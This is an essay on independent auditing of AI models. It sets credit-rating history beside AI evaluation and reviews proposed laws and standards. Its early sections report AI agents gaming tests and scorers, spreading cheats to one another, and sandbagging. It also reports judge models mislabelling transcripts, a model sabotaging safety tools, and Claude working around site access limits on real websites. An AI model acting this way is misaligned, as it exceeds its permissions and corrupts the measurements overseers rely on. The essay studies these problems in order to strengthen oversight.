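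Scoring rules can magnify the effect of even a cheating rate of about one in eight, as they did in METR's estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. It is not obvious whether an evaluator should count cheating as failure or success. A model that cheats has not shown that it can do the task, but it might have succeeded if cheating had been impossible. In a test for dangerous abilities, counting those attempts as failures could make the model look safer than it is.

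Testers can often detect cheating by reading a model's own reasoning. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 leading models tasks with natural opportunities for shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or altering the code that evaluates the work. In 72 percent of the cheating episodes, the model wrote down a rationale, a result quoted in MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026). The models often presented the shortcut as legitimate problem-solving, so the reasoning may show what a model did without showing that it meant to deceive anyone. In the other 28 percent, a tester who relied on the reasoning would have found no rationale.

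Atinafu and Cohen (2026) built a benchmark in which agents improve a machine-learning model and are judged by a single test score. An agent can corrupt that score by changing how the software calculates or reports it, or by using test data during training. The benchmark therefore starts every attempt in a fresh workspace and records which files the agent opens or changes. An evaluator with similar records would not have to ask another model whether the result was honest.

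Fresh workspaces also help because agents copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six leading models and 20,111 agents. The instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, but did not tell the agents to cheat. In the first round, when the shared record of teammates' work was empty, 33 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent of agents that saw a cheat labelled as accepted.

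Even after an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34 percent of agents still cheated. The habit also carried over to new work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70 percent cheated again on a different problem with an empty record, compared with 32 percent of those that had earlier seen an empty record.

Agents that share a record do not give an evaluator independent results. In Vaid's networks of 256 agents, 2 percent of agents without a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 44 percent of those with one. At the 2 percent rate, a group of 20 isolated agents would have about a one-in-three chance of including at least one that cheats. If the agents shared their work, the cheating could spread to many of the others, and two otherwise identical evaluations might produce very different scores. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning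 and collaboration* (2026) found that agents also collaborated on cheating outside a planned experiment. In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents worked together, unprompted, to try to fool a benchmark's automated scorer.

The highest rates in some other studies come from models that researchers had trained to cheat. *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises* trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to cheat on tasks where this caused only minor harm. GPT-4.1's rate of cheating on tasks where this meant causing significant harm rose from 28 to 78 percent. The increase shows that training a model to cheat in minor ways can make it cheat in more harmful ways, but the 78 percent is not a forecast for released models. The 28 percent is more relevant to ordinary assessments because it was GPT-4.1's rate before this training.

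### Models that grade their own family

AI tests often produce more text than people can read, so developers ask models to grade it, but a model may favour its own work. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a self-preference score of 0.520 for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023. This means GPT-4's rate of agreement with human judges was 52 percentage points higher when they had preferred its answer than when they had preferred another model's.

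To see how much this could matter, let a be the judge's rate of agreement when people prefer its own answer, and b its rate when they prefer the other one. If people are evenly split between the two models, the judge will choose its own answer in a share

½a + ½(1 − b) = ½ + ½(a − b)

of comparisons. With a − b at 0.52, that is 76 percent. On Arena's scale, a model would need a lead of about 200 points to win that often, although people in this example consider the two models equally good.

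GPT-4 is old, and current models may have a stronger or weaker preference for their own text. One explanation for this preference is that a model acting as judge favours text that is predictable to it, which would include much of its own. If so, it would also favour answers from a closely related model trained on similar data, and removing the names from the answers would not prevent either bias.

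Anthropic relies heavily on this kind of grading. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the sandbagging sample for Opus 4.6, and Claude models also searched the millions of transcripts in Anthropic's incident review. *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on that model's system card, argues that most of the card is "Claude evaluating Claude with minimal or no supervision from humans". That claim is hard to verify from outside, and it leaves out the employee survey, trials with human participants and outside tests that the card also uses. In the sandbagging check, however, a person read only the cases that Sonnet 4.5 flagged. This could correct false alarms, but nobody would have read a case that Sonnet 4.5 missed unless another check caught it.

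Model judges can be useful despite self-preference. In *EvilGenie*, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) gave agents programming problems that were easy to cheat on, for example by writing in the expected answers or editing the test files. They compared an AI judge to hidden tests and human review. The judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases, and hidden tests added very little. The result leaves open how well judges handle ambiguous cases, where they have more room to favor a related model.

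A judge might also mislabel a transcript on purpose. Anthropic has published case studies in which agents went against their user's instructions by doing this, or by trying to shape an evaluation or protect another model. Anthropic presents the cases as concrete examples of a threat to measure, so they do not show how often judges do this in routine grading.

An evaluator can reduce these risks by using another developer's model as the judge, for the reasons behind Ghanem and Al-Bander's substrate grades. The judge may still not be fully independent, because some problems are hard for everyone. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a classic software engineering experiment in which 27 versions of a program, written separately to the same specification, failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Checking a sample of the judge's decisions by hand, including cases it did not flag,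 would help more directly because it would show how much the judge misses. AISI did part of this when it tested its monitor against known examples of cheating.

### Models that repair their own tests

Developers also use models to work on the testing software. In the February 2026 system card, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used Opus 4.6 extensively "to debug its own evaluation infrastructure, analyze results, and fix issues under time pressure". The company acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence measurements of its own abilities.

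Anthropic did not consider this a significant risk for Opus 4.6. It gave two reasons: models trained by its current methods are unlikely to have dangerous, coherent misaligned goals, and it had found no evidence of such goals in Opus 4.6. The second reason is partly circular, because some of the findings behind it may have come from software that the model had helped to repair. The first does not depend on that software, but it is a general expectation about a class of models, and Opus 4.6 could be an exception. An external assessment by Apollo could have provided stronger evidence, but Apollo was unable to complete one.

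There is no evidence that Opus 4.6 tampered with anything. The closest experimental evidence comes from a model that had learned to cheat. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a study that Anthropic published in November 2025, in which an experimental model trained on real coding environments sabotaged safety tools without being trained or told to. But the researchers had deliberately made it possible for the model to learn to cheat, so the result is a warning about models whose training has already gone wrong in this way.

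Ordinary mistakes are a more immediate concern than sabotage. Anthropic warned that hurried teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand. The direction of the resulting errors depends on which scores lead people to ask for repairs. Staff may ask the model to find out what is broken when a capability score is disappointing, but not when it is pleasing. Scores could then drift upwards even if every repair were correct, just as credit ratings could if analysts looked for mistakes mainly in deals that failed. In a test for dangerous abilities, staff might check alarming scores the most, and the errors would then tend to make the model look safer.

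Anthropic's disclosure is useful partly because outsiders could not have discovered the practice from the scores. But it does not specify which tests the model worked on or how many of its changes a person reviewed. With that information, an auditor could have rerun the affected tests on software without the model's changes.

### When a model's behaviour narrows later tests

A model's behaviour in one set of tests can change what the developer is willing to test next. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US federal, state and local agencies. For example, it submitted a sensitive form when it should not have and worked around restrictions on data access. Anthropic considered the real-world impact minimal.

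The behaviour arose unprompted, in tasks unrelated to hacking, such as web searches, scientific analysis and data collection. In most cases, Claude could not finish a task as instructed and worked around the obstacle instead of stopping. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Access will stay off for all of them until Anthropic has confirmed its security and monitoring measures, according to a Korean summary of the report, *Anthropic이 공개한, Claude 모델 평가 중 발생한 4가지 의도치 않은 행동들에 대한* (2026).

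The suspension was a reasonable way to protect outsiders, and there is no sign that Anthropic wanted to avoid embarrassing results. But it meant that internal tests no longer covered the setting where the problem had appeared. An evaluator can replace the live web with saved pages or imitation sites, but these may be easier to recognise as a test. They also lack the unexpected obstacles that led Claude to go wrong on real sites.

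The Korean summary adds that Anthropic thinks clearer instructions about targets, permitted actions and network limits might have prevented some of the failures. Anthropic also recognised that people give its models ambiguous tasks every day. If developers make test instructions much clearer than real ones, the tests will be safer to run but less informative about what happens when customers use the model.

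Anthropic had already tightened its tests with an automated system, described in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that watches for a model trying to escape a testing environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Staff then have to decide how to count the interrupted run. If they drop such runs from the results, the published average will cover only the runs in which the model stayed within bounds.

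## What AI laws, agreements and standards say about who chooses the auditor

No US federal law requires anyone outside the company to check how a developer counts an interrupted run, so the developer can decide for itself. Governments, companies and evaluators have begun to write rules for outside checks, though many of these rules are voluntary or unfinished. They can be compared on five questions drawn from credit ratings: who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the scope, who sees the findings, and who checks the auditor's work. Most of the rules let the developer select and pay its auditor, and they differ mainly on the other three questions.

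### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI). The two-page text calls for four layers of control, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Each company sets up controls on its models, and an internal team checks that the controls work. An independent external auditor or evaluator then assesses them, and an independent committee of the board receives all the reports. The accord creates no legal duties. President Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves.

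Under these terms, a company picks its auditor and designs the controls the auditor tests, so an auditor could truthfully report that weak controls work as intended. The findings go to the board committee, and none of the four layers sends them to a regulator or the public. The committee resembles the audit committees that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act made responsible for hiring company auditors, but the accord gives it oversight without clearly taking hiring away from managers.

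The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December and to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They will also "aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could therefore meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor.

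The order of the dates is also a problem, because each company will have an auditor a month before it needs standards, and could ask the auditor to help write the standards the auditor will later check. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about that kind of conflict and adds that the accord does not define who may conduct an assessment or what independence requires. Two developers could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour.

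Desai, who runs the AI assurance firm Schellman, and Patrick Sullivan, of the audit firm A-LIGN, would both profit from rules that favour accredited assessors. Sullivan's *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026) argues that rules also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. They have a point despite their interest, because plants in Gujarat could buy an audit for less than it cost to take the readings, a price no honest auditor could have matched. But Desai's proposals on qualifications, methods and conflicts of interest would still let a developer choose among accredited firms, and a badly drafted accreditation rule could exclude specialists such as METR.

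### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, is much more detailed. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it in July 2026. It went to two committees, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026), and will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then.

The bill would require developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years to hire an auditor every year to check whether they follow their own published safety frameworks. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending would also have to retain an independent verification organization (IVO), a private body licensed by the government. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, including for models it uses only internally.

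The developer would choose its assessor in both cases. For the yearly audit, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and payment may not depend on the results. It is unclear whether being a large customer counts as such an interest, which would matter for Accenture's work at Anthropic. The section on IVOs has no equivalent rule on payment. It leaves conflicts of interest to regulations that a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would write, although an IVO must show that it is independent of the AI industry to get a licence. Neither section prevents a developer from replacing a strict assessor with a more lenient one, so an assessor could still soften its findings to win the next contract.

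The bill is stronger on scope. Developers would have to give IVOs timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, and the IVO's report would have to describe any material limit on what it could examine. A developer that refused access could be fined up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. The yearly total is more than a fifth of average annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, but about 2 percent for one with ten times the revenue. The IVO could still give a favourable opinion after describing what was missing, whereas a financial auditor would sometimes have to decline to give an opinion.

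The IVO would send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least once every six months. This would prevent the developer from holding back the final text, though the bill does not forbid an IVO from circulating a draft. The developer would then have 30 days to publish a redacted copy, with a justification for the redactions. Government officials who think a redaction goes too far could have the Under Secretary review it, but members of the public could not.

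The Under Secretary could order a further assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings. The Under Secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified lacked adequate safeguards, though the IVO could defend itself by showing that it had reported the problem and the developer had not fixed it. These powers go well beyond the SEC's powers over rating agencies. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on whether IVOs were independent.

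IVOs would apply a loose standard, however. Safeguards are adequate if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If an IVO thinks a model has a 1 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster, the expected loss is $10 billion, and the model passes if its expected benefits are larger. The developer could then cite its own sales forecast as evidence that its safeguards are adequate, and a lenient IVO would have wide discretion to accept it, though the regulations might limit that discretion.

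Some in the industry think the rules would be too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes a complaint about the "aggressive auditing regime" in an earlier draft.

### Licensed verifiers in the states

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has long argued for what she calls regulatory markets, in which developers must buy oversight from private regulators that the government licenses and holds to safety standards. Dean Ball, a policy writer, proposed a related scheme, and the non-profit Fathom turned it into model legislation. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an AI Frontiers essay republished by the Institute for Law and AI, summarises the case for such schemes before criticising them. Supporters argue that legislators know less about AI than developers do and that their rules soon go out of date. They say private verifiers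 are closer to the technology, and competition should make them keep their standards current.

Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* adds that verifiers should test the models themselves, using their own methods, instead of only checking that a company does what it claims. This would address a weakness in New York's RAISE Act, which requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors but not to use any. Josephine Schwab, in *Solving The RAISE Act Like a (fictional) New York Detective*, argues that the law also rewards undemanding frameworks, because it penalises developers for departing from a framework they wrote themselves. Schwab proposes accredited assessors and wants to stop confidentiality agreements from keeping findings from regulators.

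SB 813, a California bill that Fathom backed and that failed in 2026, would have let developers earn protection from lawsuits by meeting the standards of a private body accredited by the state's attorney general. Such protection could make a certificate valuable even if no customer trusted it, as capital rules did for private letter ratings.

Connecticut passed a smaller version, which Governor Ned Lamont signed on 27 May 2026, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. The state's consumer protection department may approve up to five verifiers for a pilot. A certificate would help a company in court without fully protecting it. The Connecticut General Assembly's (2026) official analysis of an April version describes the pilot as a check on compliance with state AI and data privacy laws, so the pilot may reveal little about catastrophic risks. Under that version, a policy institute would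 evaluate the pilot. If the institute had two verifiers assess the same product without telling either about the other, it could measure how much verdicts depend on the verifier. FPF's *SB 5 in Five* reports that the law's provisions take effect between October 2026 and January 2028, so evidence will take time to arrive.

The FRONTIER Act would limit such experiments. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says states could not impose new duties on developers concerning third-party audits or independent verification for catastrophic risk. It lists laws in California, New York and Illinois as examples of what the clause targets. A single national rule would spare developers conflicting demands, but researchers would lose the chance to compare states with different rules.

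### The case for compulsory insurance

AI Frontiers objects that developers would typically choose and pay their verifiers under all these schemes, which gives verifiers a reason to be lenient. The evidence from credit ratings supports this objection. Fathom partly accepts it, writing in June that a competitive marketplace "fits the voluntary tier more naturally than the mandatory one". But in July, Fathom (2026) welcomed the FRONTIER Act as a bill to build such a marketplace, even though the bill would make verification mandatory for the largest developers.

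The essay's alternative is to make developers buy liability insurance. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the resulting harm, so it has a financial reason to assess the developer accurately. A developer could still look for the most lenient insurer, but that insurer would tend to lose money.

This works best for harms that are common enough to price and small enough to cover. Suppose that a policy pays at most $1 billion, and that each year there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $100 billion. The insurer's expected payment is

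(1/1,000) × $1 billion = $1 million a year,

while the expected harm is $100 million. A safeguard that halves the risk saves the public $50 million a year but saves the insurer only $500,000. If the safeguard costs $5 million, the insurer cannot offer a large enough discount to make the developer want it. These figures are invented, but any cap on coverage has this effect on losses above the cap.

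Firms with their own capital at stake also misjudged CDOs. The insurer AIG had in effect insured tens of billions of dollars of CDO tranches, and needed a government rescue in September 2008. AI insurers would have even less loss data, and some already seem wary. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to settle insurers' outstanding requests about excluding AI risks from coverage. Insurance could still help with more ordinary harms, and an insurer's inspectors would provide a second review by people whose income does not depend on approving the model.

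### Europe's code and the standards evaluators propose

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers a way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter promise to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate their most capable models for systemic risks. They may skip this if a model is at least as safe as one already assessed, or if they cannot find a qualified evaluator despite an early search, for example through a public call open for 20 business days.

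The exception for a failed search is realistic, given how few evaluators there are, but a developer could also fail to find one because it offered terms that no good evaluator would accept. Under the code, the developer must justify to the EU's AI Office why it had no outside evaluator, or explain its choice if it appointed one. It must also send the Office any available evaluators' reports, subject to confidentiality. The clearest legal route for an assessor whom the developer did not invite is in the AI Act itself, which lets the European Commission evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access for them.

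The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, has also written a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in evaluations. It is voluntary, so an evaluator that insists on these conditions could lose work to one that doesn't, unless developers or regulators insist on them too.

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels for rating how much confidence an audit deserves. Level 1 matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Brundage and colleagues recommend it for leading developers generally, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. At level 2, auditors would see more non-public information and examine the company as a whole. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. At level 4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company.

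An auditor that a developer chose and paid could still award a high level, so the scale needs separate rules on independence. Brundage and colleagues propose standard contract terms to prevent auditor shopping, waiting periods before people move between AI companies and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. They also say alternatives to payment by the audited company should be "urgently explored".

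This table compares the texts that already apply or have reached Congress:

| Text | Selects the auditor | Pays | Sets the scope | Sees the findings | Checks the auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | Company | Company | Company, through the controls it designs | Board committee | Nobody named |
| FRONTIER Act, yearly audit | Developer | Developer, regardless of result | Developer's framework, above a legal minimum | Government and public, with redactions | No licensing body |
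| FRONTIER Act, IVO | Developer, from a licensed list | Developer, under rules still to be written | IVO, under federal rules | Government in full, public with redactions | Under Secretary |
| EU code | Developer, unless exempt | Not fixed | Code's risk categories and test conditions | AI Office | AI Office, by evaluating the model itself |

None of these texts takes the initial choice of auditor away from the developer. The Senate's 2010 proposal for credit ratings would have taken the initial choice of rating agency away from the issuer, but Congress reduced that part to a study.

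### A regulator funded by the industry

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers under the SEC's supervision and is funded by the industry. Developers would submit their models to the new body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first and later as a condition of selling them in the United States. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, report that the White House was reviewing a proposal also modelled on FINRA.

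A single body would make it harder for developers to shop for a lenient auditor. But the companies it assessed would still pay it, and Nguyen and colleagues compare this with issuer-pays ratings. FINRA addresses this conflict of interest by having more public governors than industry ones on its board. Nguyen and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because the public governors' interests can move closer to the industry's.

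They would instead separate the body's functions. Only funders outside the industry would pay for the work of deciding what counts as safe. Developers would fund shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of serving the public interest would run the evaluations. Developers would also commit money and model access together for several years, so that they could not quietly withdraw either. This last proposal fits AI better than a rule about fees alone, because evaluators need access as well as money.

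One difficulty with the proposal, Nguyen and colleagues warn, is that a body with access to every leading unreleased model would be a prime target for spies. They also say that nobody has yet done such evaluation at scale. They recommend certifying a developer's processes and monitoring because a certificate for one version of a model soon goes out of date.

### Pressure on public assessors

A government assessor does not depend on developers' fees, but it can come under political pressure. The US government's testing centre, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is part of the Commerce Department. *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (Reuters, October 2026) repeats a report by The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems.

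In November the Associated Press reported that CAISSI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that this had raised concerns about the centre's independence (PBS News, *AP sources*, 2026). ABC News' version, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), adds that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. There is no public evidence that anyone changed a test result, but outsiders are unlikely to notice a change if the centre publishes nothing.

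The government's process for reviewing models before release is also secret. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked President Trump in September to publish the voluntary framework behind an executive order of 2 June. Without the text, the public cannot tell what the government tests for or what happens when a model does badly.

These reports matter for the FRONTIER Act because the Commerce Secretary would appoint the official who licenses IVOs. An administration that wanted quick releases could press that official to tolerate lenient verifiers, and one that disliked a particular developer could press for harsh ones. Fixed terms for the official, published reasons for each licensing decision, and keeping several assessors outside the government would each give some protection.

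### Which remedies carry over

The table below lists eight remedies from finance and related auditing, how well each has worked, and what could stop it from working for AI.

| Remedy | Evidence so far | What AI would need | What could break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned auditors | Strong in Gujarat, but only in a package with central pay and re-checks; untried for credit ratings | A body that matches evaluators to models | Too few qualified evaluators, or a developer's right to reject one |
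| Pooled payment | Part of the same package; S&P's switch in 1974 suggests that the payer matters | A fixed levy, and guaranteed access | Developers that can still withhold access |
| Disclosure of every engagement | Good in theory, little tested | A register that records each assessment when it starts | Secret launch plans, informal advice and internal tests |
| Access for unhired assessors | Weak: the SEC's rule has probably produced no unsolicited ratings | Money for the work as well as access | Theft of model weights |
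| Rotation | Mixed, and mostly discouraging for whole firms | Several evaluators who could take over | Releases that come faster than a newcomer can learn |
| Scope limitation statements | Long-standing practice in financial auditing, no trial | Standard wording, and consequences when an auditor disclaims | Customers and regulators who ignore the statement |
| Inspection of auditors | Good, from Gujarat and from studies of PCAOB access | Saved test records and the exact model version | Political pressure, or a model that recognises the re-check |
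| Liability for auditors | Weak | Auditors with enough money to pay | Losses far larger than any auditor's assets |

Assigning evaluators to developers could work even though evaluators are scarce. If only two organisations can test for a certain risk, a lottery gives each of them half the work no matter how strict either one is, so neither gets more work by being lenient. But if the developer can reject one of them, perhaps on security grounds, it can in effect choose the other. An assignment system for AI would therefore need someone other than the developer to decide whether such objections are valid. It would also need to guarantee evaluators access to models, or they could still worry about being shut out of the next one.

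Inspection seems easier to introduce, because it doesn't require developers to give up their choice of auditor. If six developers met the FRONTIER Act's higher threshold, IVOs would produce about a dozen regular reports a year, few enough for an inspector to examine them all. The inspector should repeat individual tests as well as reading the verdict. If an auditor has falsified k results and the inspector repeats a random share q of them, the chance of catching at least one is

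1 − (1 − q)^k.

With Gujarat's 20 percent re-check rate, an auditor who falsified ten results would get caught about 89 percent of the time, but one who falsified a report's only verdict would get caught 20 percent of the time. Re-checks of AI tests are also harder to interpret than re-checks of pollution, because the same model can give different answers on different runs. Inspectors would need to repeat each test enough times to tell a false report from ordinary variation.

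Scope limitation statements take little effort to write, and METR's November review of Anthropic's Risk Report came close to one. They matter only if a bad one has consequences, as it does for US-listed companies but not yet for AI developers. A government could give the statements more force by refusing to buy a model without an adequate audit opinion. Brundage and colleagues propose putting audit requirements into public procurement, though a government in a hurry to use a model might waive them.

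The FRONTIER Act goes some way towards full disclosure. By the time it releases a model, a developer would have to publish each assessment of catastrophic risk conducted under its framework, with the results, and say how far it used third parties. A test outside the framework might not count, so a developer could still run an informal one first. Registering assessments as they begin would help to close that gap. To protect its launch plans, a developer could register assessments confidentially with a regulator and make the entries public when it releases the model. Readers would then know when an assessment had produced no report, and shopping failed under that condition in Sangiorgi and Spatt's model.

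Rotating evaluators looks much less promising. AI evaluators already have little time with each model, and switching organisations would lose what the previous one had learned about a developer's systems. Changing only the person who leads the evaluation would lose less of that knowledge, and the Chinese evidence on audit partners gives some support for this approach. Opening models to every qualified outsider would help critics check a developer's claims, but few have the money to do so, and each extra copy of a model's weights increases the risk of theft. Giving outsiders access on the developer's premises would reduce that risk, but they would still need money for the work.

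The experience with rating agencies shows a risk in making auditors liable for their work. The Dodd-Frank Act exposed the agencies to lawsuits over ratings that issuers quoted in official offering documents. In July 2010 the large agencies refused to let issuers quote their ratings, and SEC staff had to suspend a disclosure requirement to keep the market for asset-backed securities open. AI evaluators are smaller and scarcer. METR's $71 million in recent commitments would cover about 7 percent of a $1 billion loss, the smallest property loss that the FRONTIER Act counts as catastrophic. There is therefore a practical reason to shield licensed IVOs from lawsuits, but the bill's shield is very broad. It would protect them against all claims except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, so the main penalty for careless work would be the threat of losing their licence.

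### Effects of the model that no finance remedy reaches

All eight remedies change the incentives of assessors or companies, or how much others can learn about their work, but not how a model behaves when it recognises a test. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, an auditor whom a regulator assigned by lottery and paid from a pool would underestimate its misbehaviour as much as one the developer picked, provided both used the same kind of test.

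A re-check could even add false confidence. If a model recognises both the original test and the re-check, the two results will agree but both will be wrong. Under Gujarat's pay rules, the auditor would then earn a bonus for an inaccurate report. Inspectors would have to check part of the work by a different method, such as reviewing a random sample of the model's ordinary use.

A model that deliberately underperforms raises the same difficulty. An auditor can disclose that a developer withheld records, but cannot list an ability that the model has successfully hidden. Changing auditors does not help much if their AI tools share the same blind spots. Independence rules could require tools from different model families, but finance has no tested version of this remedy. Financial auditors have long dealt with dishonest clients, whereas an honest AI developer may unknowingly pass on evidence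 that its own model has distorted.

The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem. It counts a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls as a critical safety incident if the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happened outside a test designed to provoke it. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning enough to believe it had happened.
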